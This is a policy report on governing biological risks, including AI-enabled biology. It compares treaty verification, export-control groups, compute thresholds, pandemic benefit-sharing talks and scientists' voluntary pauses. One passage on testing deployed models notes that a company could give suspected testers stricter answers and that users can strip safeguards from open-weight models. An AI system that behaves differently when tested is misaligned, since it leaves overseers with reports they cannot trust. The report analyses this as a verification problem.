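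Vaynman and Volpe attribute this design to an unusual combination of chemical weapons' narrow military role and the widespread civilian use of chemicals. Armies had few secrets to lose, but chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. An agreement on commercial AI models would face similar objections from companies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's record is mixed. In its first 25 years no member requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because a request amounts to a public accusation. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but the OPCW later found that the declaration was incomplete and that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons again. Still, the inspectors produced findings that other governments could act on.

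### Why biology is harder to inspect

Nuclear inspection relies mainly on accounting for material, which does not work in biology because living organisms multiply. A laboratory could account for every sample on the day of a visit and still grow a large stock from one of them later. Inspectors would have to judge purpose from indirect signs that can each have an innocent explanation, such as a factory with far more capacity than its declared products need, gaps in its records or unexplained military funding.

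Vaynman and Volpe place biology in the dead zone only from 1953, the year they give for the start of the molecular biology revolution. Military and civilian work already looked alike before then, but biotechnology had fewer uses. Now that medicine, farming and industry all depend on it, an inspector can learn valuable trade secrets almost anywhere. A visit to a biodefence laboratory could also reveal which diseases a country cannot yet treat. The United States objected that inspectors under the failed BWC protocol could not rule out a weapons programme and that their visits would expose secrets. These objections correspond to both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions.

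Some biological inspection can still be worthwhile, because monitors need only detect enough cheating to make it not worth the risk. A modest chance of exposure might deter a government that expected little from biological weapons, but it would not deter one that valued them as highly as the Soviet Union did, which is the kind other countries most want to inspect.

Governments can also verify one another's preventive measures without entering a laboratory. An auditor can check whether a foreign DNA supplier screens its orders by placing a harmless test order and seeing whether the supplier asks questions. This reveals no military secrets, and the supplier does not have to cooperate. Safeguards against individual attackers may therefore be easier to verify than a government's promise not to make weapons.

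### What an inspector could check in AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be in the dead zone as well. Any sign of what a system is for may be hidden in its code, and a government that disclosed the code could expose other weapons and commercial products. They suggest that states agree on rules for behaviour, which others can observe, instead of limits on capabilities. The disadvantage is that a state can respond only after a violation has done damage, which in biology could mean an epidemic.

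An agreement on biological safeguards could be narrower than a limit on military AI. It might require companies to test new models for dangerous biological abilities and to put safeguards on the models they offer to the public. Inspectors could check computing sites, tests and the safeguards in use, and the trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing secrets differs for each.

Large computing sites are the easiest to find, since they use many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. They are also expensive. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. But finding a site does not reveal whether its chips are training a new model, answering customers or forecasting the weather. In an appendix, Vaynman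 and Volpe rate high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, although this was a quick illustration and not a full case study.

Tests before release provide more direct evidence of what a model can do in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes an uplift study in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without the model. An inspector could check that the company tested the model it later released, that the testers tried hard enough and that the company reported the results accurately. The results would be sensitive, because a rival government could learn from them what the model can do. One solution is to publish only whether the model passed and show the details only to a small group that both sides trust.

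A few companies have begun to offer access of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the outside evaluators the company has promised, who would come from several organisations, verify safety practices and report incidents. They would also monitor three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. None of these tracks biological risk, so evaluators would have to cover it in their wider review of safety practices. The plan is also voluntary, and a foreign government might not trust evaluators whom an American company had admitted.

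Such access would especially help governments, which usually learn of a new danger after companies do. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) call for a permanent forum where developers and outside security experts would decide together which new capabilities need closer examination or limits.

Safeguards on deployed models are the easiest to check from outside. Anyone with an account can ask a model questions it should refuse, and the American testing centre CAISI has already compared the refusals of Chinese and American models. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such testing is monitoring that needs no cooperation and exposes few secrets. But it covers only the public version. A company could give a suspected tester stricter answers, a government could use a copy without safeguards, and users of an open-weight model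 can remove the safeguards.

An AI agreement could borrow challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that suspected a model violated the agreement could demand a supervised test at short notice, while the weights stayed on the developer's own computers. Developers could also keep the most hazardous biological abilities in separate models for approved scientists, much as missiles are kept separate from space rockets. Inspectors could then concentrate on those models and would not need to see the rest.

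### Why computation thresholds miss small biological tools

Nobody can inspect every AI model, so governments need a way to choose which ones to inspect. Many proposals use a threshold of training computation, the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model, and a common threshold is 10²⁶ operations. This is practical because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, and because training a model above the threshold requires a site large enough for others to notice. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to carry out 10²⁶, so a developer has to run tens of thousands of chips together to finish within weeks.

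Biological design tools can be far smaller. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each unit of data. Training a tool with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion units of protein or genetic sequence would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/170,000 of the threshold. The same single chip could finish in a week, and no inspector would notice. The tool could still outperform a much larger chatbot at one dangerous task, because all its training went into biology.

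US President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a separate reporting threshold for biological models. Developers had to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower threshold would have covered some large biological models, but the tool in the example used about 170 times too little computation to reach it. A threshold low enough to include that tool would also cover a great deal of ordinary university research.

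The 10²⁶ threshold now misses leading general models too. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that much recent progress had come from better algorithms, so training computation was a weaker guide to a model's abilities than outsiders had assumed. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently.

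In the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one contributor called this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Another pointed out that the statement covers most of the year's models, so the most capable ones may still have exceeded 10²⁶. Inspectors could still find the largest training runs, but a government that monitored only those would miss models capable enough to matter.

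Kaplan was responding to a different proposal, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss tracks general ability more closely than computation does, but it does not reflect the later training that teaches a model to solve scientific problems. It is also a weak measure of biological ability, since a developer could remove hazardous biological data from the training set and barely change the overall score.

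For biological tools, regulators would do better to start from a tool's training data and tested capabilities, as the RAND Europe risk index does. This takes more expert work than measuring computation, and someone has to find the tools first. Computation thresholds would remain useful for deciding which large general models to test.

### An eight-part comparison with older weapons

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, takes a broader view and asks whether AI is harder to govern than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons were. The paper compares them on eight dimensions:

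| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Overlap of military and economic motives | Mainly military, with a large civilian industry | Mainly military, with a civilian power sector | Almost complete |
| Separating civilian from military use | Possible to a limited extent | Possible to a limited extent | Not possible |
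| Verification | Inspections for chemical, none for biological | Inspectors can observe materials | Difficult, though large computing sites are partly visible |
| Effect on reputation | Strong taboo | Both stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High for leading models, lower for copying them |
| Time to reach an agreement | Decades | Decades | Possibly much less |

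Dasdan concludes that AI is worse placed on most of the eight dimensions. The ratings are the author's own judgements, as the paper acknowledges, and several are open to question. Chemical and biological weapons share a column, although verification is where they differ most, since only chemical weapons have an inspection system. The first three dimensions overlap heavily because AI scores badly on all of them mostly for being widely useful, so counting dimensions exaggerates how much worse placed it is. The last row compares how long past treaties took with a guess about the future.

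Dasdan rates "transformative" AI, meaning systems that approach or exceed human intelligence. Biological safeguards would rate better on several dimensions. A company that blocks help with dangerous pathogens gives up little of its model's economic value. Helping someone start an epidemic would bring disgrace rather than prestige. Most customers would hardly notice the missing ability and would not need a substitute. Verification would remain difficult, and barriers to entry would be lower than in the table, because small teams can build biological tools. The comparison is therefore a better argument against expecting a treaty that limits AI as a whole than against expecting an agreement on biological safeguards.

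### The American plan to verify the ban with AI

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had opposed new verification measures for more than two decades, so the announcement surprised many specialists. NTI welcomed the attention from a head of state and supported using advanced technology to strengthen the convention. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the treaty's members to use the political opening and spend less time analysing the details.

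The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an account by a long-standing observer of BWC meetings, reports that the White House and the State Department published no plan. The United States submitted no paper on the subject to the working group that met in Geneva that December. Instead, it held a lunchtime event on the 15th, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments complete their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his closing remarks and did not connect it with AI. The speakers avoided questions about how anyone would establish that such a system worked.

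DiNanno's suggestions are useful, but most would help a government carry out its own duties rather than check another's compliance. The strongest case for AI in verification is that it could search publications, trade records, satellite images and declarations for inconsistencies that human analysts would miss. This would raise the chance of detecting a violation without sending anyone into a laboratory, and so avoid much of the trade-off between transparency and security. This approach would work less well against a government that kept its weapons work out of all these sources.

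False alarms are another problem, and Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitors never raise them. Suppose there are 10,000 biological facilities in the world and 10 of them do illegal work. An AI system that identified 90% of the illegal sites and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would produce 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. Someone would have to visit the flagged sites to find out which ones were doing illegal work, and the BWC has no inspectors.

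AI might also make those visits less revealing. In principle, software could examine a laboratory's confidential records on site and report only whether they were consistent with its declaration, much as SecureDNA checks encrypted orders without reading them. Both governments would have to trust the software, and the laboratory could still supply false records. Russia and the United States are unlikely to accept each other's systems, so an international body would probably have to build and test the software. BWC members have not created such a body, and the group due to discuss verification would not begin work until 2027.

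## Supplier groups, Security Council duties and the dispute over access

Governments that cannot agree on inspections can still control what their companies sell, require one another to pass laws, or pay for precautions abroad, all without a new treaty that every country must accept. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) finds no "integrated, comprehensive global framework" for the dangers of bioengineering, only a messy set of overlapping treaties, organisations and networks. Some of these have changed what countries do, but they have also contributed to a long dispute over who gets access to modern biology.

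### The Australia Group

During the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, a United Nations investigation into chemical attacks found that some of the ingredients and equipment had come from Western countries. In response, 15 states formed the Australia Group in 1985 to coordinate their export controls. It is a supplier group, a limited set of states that make or sell a sensitive good and agree on common rules for exporting it. In 1991, it extended its controls from chemical weapons to biological weapons as well (Brockmann, 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). It now has 42 member countries and the European Union.

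A country that refuses a suspicious order on its own bears a first-mover cost, because its company loses the sale to a foreign rival. The Australia Group reduces this cost partly by having members use the same control lists, so their exporters need licences for the same items. The five lists cover chemical ingredients, chemical equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The equipment lists include related technology and software.

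Members also follow a "no undercut" policy. Suppose Germany refuses to let a company sell a fermenter to a foreign laboratory, and the laboratory then tries to buy a similar one from a Japanese manufacturer. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), Japan should consult Germany before it grants a licence, unless the German refusal has expired or Germany has withdrawn it. Japan then learns why Germany refused, and cannot approve the sale without Germany's knowledge. But it may still approve the sale, since the guidelines leave each decision to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgment".

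The rules carry no penalties. Participation is voluntary, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, and countries apply the controls at their own discretion. Members probably comply because they have similar interests, meet every year and would notice if one of them kept making sales that the others had refused. Outsiders cannot check this, because members keep their refusals confidential. Many countries outside the group have copied its lists, which is better evidence of its influence.

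The Australia Group's main weaknesses are its slowness and limited membership. It decides by consensus and meets at most twice a year, and governments hesitate to restrict a new technology that may bring them business. Even so, Brockmann finds that it has agreed changes to its lists more consistently than the three similar groups for nuclear, missile and conventional military technology. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007. Russia and China are not members, so a new rule on AI models would not bind the Chinese companies that publish the most capable open-weight models.

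Countries can also promise to follow the guidelines without becoming members. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro did so in 2025. After its June meeting, the Australia Group (2026) reported that members had discussed the benefits and risks of AI, but it announced no controls on AI models. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* urges the group to give this work priority.

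### A duty imposed on every state

A supplier group binds only its members, but the UN Security Council can bind every UN member. In April 2004 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which forbids states to help non-state actors, such as terrorists and smugglers, obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires every state to pass and enforce laws against such activities and maintain effective export controls. According to Brockmann, no earlier international law had required all states to control exports.

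The Council could agree partly because the resolution targeted people whom all its permanent members feared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It did not limit the permanent members' own weapons. Some other governments objected that 15 states were making law for the whole world.

The Council's 1540 Committee monitors implementation of the resolution. The table combines figures from the committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) and a United Nations record of national reports.

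| What states have done | Number |
|---|---|
| Sent a first report | 185 of 193 states |
| Sent first and additional reports, in total | 539 reports |
| Added information in the latest reporting period | 2 states |
| Sent a voluntary action plan | 39 states |
| Named a national contact point | 157 states |

Almost every state has reported at least once, a better record than for the BWC's yearly declarations. But those 185 states have submitted only 539 reports in more than two decades, fewer than three each. The United Nations' *Guidelines for Reporting* set no template or specific requirements, so a report may describe a working licensing system or a plan for one. The committee can offer help and send reminders, but it cannot punish a state that does nothing.

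In South-East Asia, enforcement lags behind reporting. By March 2026, nearly 22 years after the resolution, six of ASEAN's eleven members had passed export control laws. UNODA presents this as considerable progress, and many of the remaining laws are missing more because governments lack staff and expertise than because they object. To work on its action plan in April 2026, Costa Rica had to bring together nearly 20 ministries and institutions at a workshop that Germany paid for. The committee itself still had no chair for the year in March 2026, so the United States had to brief the Council on its work.

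Even so, the resolution appears to have changed national laws. Brockmann reports that the number of countries with export controls has grown significantly since 2004, and most of them use some version of the Australia Group's lists. The resolution gave these countries a legal duty, the Australia Group gave them a text to copy, and foreign donors trained their officials. Because all this happened together, nobody can say how much the duty would have achieved alone.

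### Paying for other countries' precautions

The largest programme of that kind began in June 2002, when the leaders of the main industrial democracies and Russia, known as the Group of Eight (G8), launched the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. They promised up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States. Most of the early projects were in Russia, where donors helped to destroy chemical weapons, dismantle old nuclear submarines and find civilian work for weapons scientists.

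The donors were protecting themselves as well as Russia. Terrorists who stole a Russian weapon could have used it anywhere, so securing a poorly guarded Russian weapons store could protect Americans or Germans more than spending the same money at home. Rich countries paid for smallpox eradication abroad for the same reason. The partnership has since extended its work to other regions and to biological security. The Group of Seven now leads it without Russia.

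Money helps most when a government wants to act but can't afford to. Foreign funding helped Russia destroy the chemical weapons it had declared and agreed to give up, a task it finished in 2017. The following year, attackers used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain holds the Russian state responsible. The funding could not make Russia give up what it had chosen to hide. Funding can also run short. At a March 2026 meeting on Resolution 1540, UN officials said that the available money was shrinking and competition for it was growing.

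### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive

Under all three arrangements, a country that does too little keeps most of the benefits of other countries' efforts. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used trade restrictions to address this kind of free-riding. It required its members to cut their production and use of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) common in refrigerators and spray cans. Because the ozone layer protects everyone from ultraviolet radiation, a country could have left the cuts to others and still benefited. Members therefore had to stop buying CFCs from countries that did not join, and later to stop selling CFCs to those countries and buying products that contained CFCs from them.

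The earlier example of ten countries shows how such a rule works. A safeguard costs each country 3 and brings it 1 unit of safety, so adopting it leaves the country 2 worse off. Now suppose trade with each of the other nine countries is worth 1, and members of an agreement trade only with members:

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Better choice |
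|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 6 | Stay out |
| 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 4 | Stay out |
| 6 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 3 | Join |
| 9 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 0 | Join |

The table leaves out the safety that each country gets from the others' safeguards, because a country gets that whether or not it joins. Once six countries have joined, the rest want to follow, but an agreement with fewer than six would collapse. The trade rule has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. To guard against a weak start, the negotiators agreed that the protocol would take effect only after at least 11 states, with two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

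A threat to restrict trade with outsiders works only if they believe that members will carry it out, which may be doubtful when members would lose trade too. Members of the agreement on CFCs had good reasons to carry it out. If they had cut their own production but kept importing CFCs, factories could have moved to countries outside the agreement, and members would have lost the business without saving the ozone layer. Members also made and bought most of the world's CFCs, so outsiders had more to lose. Customs officers could identify the chemicals and most of the products that contained them.

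Countries had reasons to join besides the penalties. Developing countries got ten extra years to make the cuts, and in 1990 the members created a fund to help pay for them. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol. Companies had also found substitutes, which made the cuts cheaper than many had feared.

### When the good is copied rather than shipped

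A fermenter is a physical object, so a buyer cannot get one if every seller refuses. Sellers cannot block access to an open-weight model in this way, because anyone can download it.

Export rules can still cover a model that a company keeps private. The Australia Group's guidelines already apply to "intangible" transfers, such as sending software abroad over the internet. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Such a rule would not stop foreigners from using a closed model through an app, because they receive only its answers, not its weights. A government would need separate rules to cover access through apps.

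The no-undercut policy could be useful to AI companies, since users whom one developer refuses can turn to another, as in the Anthropic cases. If developers told one another which customers they had banned for dangerous biological work, each could consult the others before accepting a customer who had been banned elsewhere. But the policy would be harder to apply to AI users, who can hide their identities, than to buyers of fermenters, who must give a delivery address. Companies would also need legal protection to share customers' names.

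Members can block an unlisted item if they suspect that someone wants it for a weapon, but the no-undercut policy does not apply to these "catch-all" refusals. Until members agree to list a new biological design tool, one government could therefore approve a transfer that another had blocked, without consulting that government.

Resolution 1540 is relevant to this problem despite its age, because it concerns non-state actors and covers technology as well as materials. It relies partly on international and national control lists to define the items that states must control, so if the Australia Group listed a dangerous type of biological tool, states outside the group would arguably have a duty to control it too. But a country that still lacks a basic export law is unlikely to supervise software well, and customs inspections would not detect downloads.

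Financial support is well suited to the builders of biological design tools, many of whom work in small university groups. Donors could fund a shared service that checks users' identities and hosts risky tools, so that each group need not build its own. This could bring safeguards to many more tools, but it would have little effect on a large company that publishes its models to win users from its rivals.

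A trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's is the hardest measure to adapt to open-weight models. A member that blocked a foreign model would deprive its own companies of it but gain little safety, because attackers could still get a copy. Outsiders would therefore have reason to doubt that the ban would last. Products made with the model would be no easier to control. The Protocol's members considered restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and decided that this was not feasible. Restricting proteins designed with an unsafe tool would pose the same difficulty, because customs officers cannot tell how a protein was designed.

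Trade restrictions are more promising for the physical goods used alongside AI, such as synthetic DNA and the machines that make it. A country that bought only from suppliers that screen their orders would protect its own screened suppliers from cheaper rivals that don't, so its threat to restrict trade would be credible for the same reason as with CFCs. The American market-access approach to DNA screening already works partly this way.

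### The promise in Article X

Many developing countries see export controls as a breach of the BWC. Under Article X, members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and have a right to take part in it. The article also says members should avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development when they carry out the treaty. On this view, countries gave up biological weapons in return for a share in peaceful biology, and suppliers then added conditions.

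The complaint also concerns who makes the rules. The Australia Group chooses its own members and meets in private, yet its lists affect buyers everywhere. Brockmann reports that outsiders have seen it as a "secret, exclusive, cartel-like structure". A BWC member in good standing can still have an order refused, and it has no international body to appeal to. Buyers also suspect commercial motives, and the growing use of export controls in the US-China rivalry has made that suspicion harder to dismiss.

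China put these grievances into three resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2021, 2022 and 2024. All the Australia Group's members voted against them or abstained. India, the only recent member from Asia, abstained each time. Kazakhstan had promised to follow the group's guidelines but voted for all three resolutions. A government can therefore accept the controls in practice and still object to how a few countries set them.

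Supporters reply that the controls protect every state, including those whose orders exporters refuse. They point out that Article X promises exchange only for peaceful purposes, and that Article III forbids members from helping anyone make biological weapons. Exporters therefore have to judge what buyers intend. The Australia Group also argues that controls make trade possible, because companies will sell sensitive equipment more readily to a country that can prevent its misuse. Brockmann cites research suggesting that countries with thorough export controls have become more trusted trading partners.

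An export control can leave some countries worse off even if it protects everyone. Suppose a control gives every country 1 unit of safety, but a country whose vaccine factory cannot buy a fermenter loses 3 units. That country is 2 units worse off overall. How often this happens is unknown because exporting governments keep their refusals secret. They could publish yearly totals with general reasons, which would give both sides of the dispute evidence without revealing what intelligence agencies knew about a buyer.

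Transfer controls were still in dispute when the BWC working group met in August 2026. India and Norway led the talks on them, and CBW Events reports that one of the two facilitators saw only "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone" for a compromise. Delegates could not settle whether the text should refer to "peaceful uses" or to purposes that the convention does not prohibit. On the last day they agreed on a paragraph about restrictions that recalled what earlier review conferences had said, but they left one of its two sub-paragraphs open. By restating old compromises, delegates kept the talks going without deciding whether a buyer may challenge a refused transfer.

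### Vaccines in return for samples

In the dispute over pandemics, richer countries want poorer ones to share early samples of new viruses and their genetic sequences, which scientists need to develop vaccines. Countries that share them want a guaranteed supply of the vaccines in return, to avoid a repeat of the shortages during COVID-19.

The World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025, which WHO describes as the world's first. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would set aside 20% of their production for WHO to distribute, at least half of it as a donation. But governments left the detailed terms to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and the agreement cannot open for signature until the assembly adopts that annex.

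Negotiators did not finish the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex in time for the May 2026 assembly, which gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) attributes the deadlock largely to a disagreement over contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 states, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would oblige users to share benefits as soon as they received a sample. The EU and other industrialised countries objected that strict terms from the start would slow research, burden small companies and encourage people to get samples elsewhere.

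Two designs were under discussion in July 2026. The African countries' design would let each country keep control of its samples and raw data and give access through a network coordinated by WHO. The EU's design would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules. Both include binding contracts and a permanent identifier for each sample, so that others could trace where it came from. They differ on how much control the country of origin would keep and when a user would start to owe something in return.

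Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that samples give poorer countries much bargaining power. A company can often get the same virus from another country or the sequence from an open database, and proving which source it used may be impractical. He proposes that governments instead demand a share of the vaccines when a manufacturer applies for official approval, because it cannot sell them without that approval.

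Love's proposal applies pressure where it is easiest to enforce. But the most valuable drug markets are mostly in rich countries, so poorer countries would depend on those governments to make demands for them. During COVID-19, the same governments bought the first doses for their own people. A contract signed with WHO would give the organisation its own legal claim, which helps explain why almost every regional bloc insisted on contracts in September (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Governments could also combine the two methods by making approval conditional on a signed contract.

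The September round ended without consensus, but *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that delegates said their positions were moving closer. After the next round, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) reported on 13 November that governments still aimed to finish the annex by May 2027.

Once a genetic sequence is published, its source can no longer charge for it or set conditions, as with a published AI model. The annex could also affect AI more directly, because developers train biological tools on genetic sequences. Negotiators disagree about whether users should have to register before they see the data. Registration would create a record of who had obtained sensitive sequences, but it would also add a barrier for scientists who need them quickly in an outbreak.

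### What poorer countries could ask for on AI

NTI's *Exploring AI-Biosecurity Governance in the Global South* found that only 27% of 141 developing countries, or about 38, had a national AI strategy. None of the strategies dealt with biosecurity. The count predates the Paris AI summit of February 2025, so the number has probably risen since. The African Union's draft AI policy and ASEAN's guide to AI ethics also left out biological risk.

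NTI proposes that these countries add biosecurity to their AI plans, invest in public health and DNA screening, and use international meetings to press for strict rules in the countries where companies develop the models. It wants those rules to allow AI that improves health care. The usual complaint under Article X is about access, but under these proposals the countries would also ask rich countries to regulate their own companies more. The argument that controls protect all states is stronger in this case because a country with few hospitals and no vaccine industry would suffer badly in an epidemic and gives up little when a company abroad has to test its models.

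Access would still be a problem if companies met such rules by refusing service to whole countries. Vetting individual laboratories would be fairer, provided that a university in Nairobi could prove its legitimacy as easily as one in Boston. Poorer countries have some power to insist on this because, although most have no leading AI developer to restrain, they regulate the laboratories and DNA suppliers on their territory. Rich countries need their cooperation to close gaps in screening, and could offer money, vaccines or access to restricted tools in return.

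## Voluntary restraint by scientists and companies

Scientists have sometimes stopped work they thought dangerous before any government told them to. If AI developers did the same, safeguards would depend less on treaties and export rules that take years to negotiate. Biology offers three cases to learn from: a pause in genetic engineering in the 1970s, a pause in bird-flu research in 2012, and a recent call never to create "mirror life". Four questions help to explain how well each has held:

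- How many people could do the work?
- What did they give up by stopping?
- Would others notice if someone carried on?
- Did the organisations that pay for research support the pause?

As in the unilateralist's curse, any one scientist or company can break a voluntary pause, so a pause is less likely to hold when more of them could do the work or when it must last longer. Suppose five laboratories could do the work and each has an independent 2% chance of breaking the pause in any year. The pause then has a 90% chance of lasting one year (0.98⁵), but only a 36% chance of lasting ten (0.98⁵⁰). With 50 laboratories, it would have a 36% chance of lasting just one year.

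### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to put genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a modified bacterium or virus would escape and make people ill. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to each experiment's risk.

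Nobody is known to have broken the pause. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and the pause only delayed their research by about seven months. Many also depended on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which issued its own safety rules in June 1976.

The meeting was less harmonious than its reputation suggests. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but came to oppose delaying research over "unknown and unquantifiable dangers", according to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*. The historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" in Ornes (2026), *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and Campos says that participants began to draft guidelines only after lawyers raised liability. Fear of lawsuits may therefore have contributed as much to the agreement as conscience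 did.

Restraint became harder once scientists were competing with each other. In 1977 a San Francisco team competing to copy the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. Even with official rules in place, outsiders had no quick way to detect the breach, and the public learned of it months later from a report in the journal *Science*.

### The bird-flu pause

In 2011, two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, modified the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a substitute for people. An American advisory board asked journals to leave out the details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. They later extended the pause, which lasted a year.

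Researchers observed the pause, but it applied only to new experiments. They gave up a year's work and still received full credit for what they had already done. The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012, and journals published both teams' results in full during the pause, making public the knowledge that had caused the alarm.

Funders strongly influenced how the pause ended. In January 2013 the researchers declared it over in countries that had settled their safety conditions. Those working in the United States or with American money had to wait for the government to decide what it would fund, which it did the next month. Elsewhere, the scientists who wanted to do the experiments had largely decided for themselves when to restart.

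The dispute soon returned, and in October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, and asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. It lifted the restrictions in 2017. Filippa Lentzos, a security specialist at King's College London, told Zadeh that many results then appeared at once and that "it seemed like work had continued in the background". Her impression does not prove a breach, since NIH had exempted some projects. But it shows how little outsiders can learn about a pause when researchers decide when to publish. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for the most dangerous research of this kind until officials had written a new policy.

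### The warning against mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves, but life almost always uses only one. A mirror organism would be made entirely of the opposite forms. No such organism exists. Many scientists fear that mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants with little to stop them, because immune systems and the natural predators of bacteria rely heavily on molecular shape.

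Voluntary restraint can't begin until someone with the right expertise looks at the work, and researchers were slow to recognise the danger of mirror bacteria. Chemists mentioned it briefly in 1992. In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists at an American workshop chose mirror bacteria as an exciting project for public funding, and according to Zadeh, one team then received grants of about $4 million. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended the workshop, told Ornes that nobody in the room specialised in immunology or infectious disease.

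Over the next few years, a growing group of scientists asked experts in other fields to find a flaw in the argument that mirror life would be catastrophic, and became more worried when those experts could not. On 12 December 2024, 38 researchers from 10 countries published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for such work (American Association of Immunologists [AAI], 2025). Several of the researchers had previously hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves, including Kate Adamala, a biochemist who had shared the 2019 grants.

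Mirror life is a favourable case for voluntary restraint on three of the four questions. Nobody can make it yet, and most experts think it is 10 to 30 years away. Scientists and companies lose little by renouncing it, because chemists can already make the medically useful mirror molecules without a living organism. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* finds "no beneficial application" for the bacteria. Several American funders have said they will not support attempts to create them, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria believe nobody is now trying.

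Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life, but a test that identifies the organism would not reveal a laboratory still trying to make one. Lentzos wants funders and journals to act as gatekeepers because scientists' careers depend on both, though she admits that this would stop only legitimate work. Funders that sign NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* promise to review a project's biosecurity risks before funding it and to assess afterwards whether the researchers followed good practice.

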